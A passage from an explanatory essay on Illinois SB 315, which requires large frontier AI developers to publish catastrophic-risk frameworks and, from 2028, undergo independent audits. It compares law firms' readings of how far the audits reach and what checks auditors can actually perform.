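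### The audits required in Illinois

A new Illinois law requires something close to that missing check. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and risks from using models inside the company.

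Annual independent audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. It also describes rules on conflicts of interest and publication of the auditor's report.

Law firms differ in how they describe the scope of audits under Illinois's AI safety law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers compliance with the law's obligations and the internal controls for ensuring it. DLA Piper (2026) describes a narrower audit, which covers compliance with the section on frameworks and ends in a report with recommendations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, auditors examine the models' risks and mitigations.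 The difference matters because an auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without judging whether those tests could detect the danger.

Even the narrower audit would be useful. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the law as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. If a framework promises a security test before every release, the auditor can compare the release dates with the test records and find any test the company skipped. Transluce and Apollo aren't doing this kind of checking in their pilots at OpenAI.

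Like DO-178C, the audit would depend on someone else's hazard analysis, but here the developer writes much of the standard itself. An auditor can check little in a promise such as "We will keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level", but can easily check "We will not let the model use tools until two named reviewers have approved its containment tests." The specific promise is also easier to fail, so a developer that wants a clean report has some reason to prefer the vague one. The required subjects and published reports counter this incentive, and an auditor with the technical expertise in AI safety that the law requires could recommend replacing promises that nobody can check.
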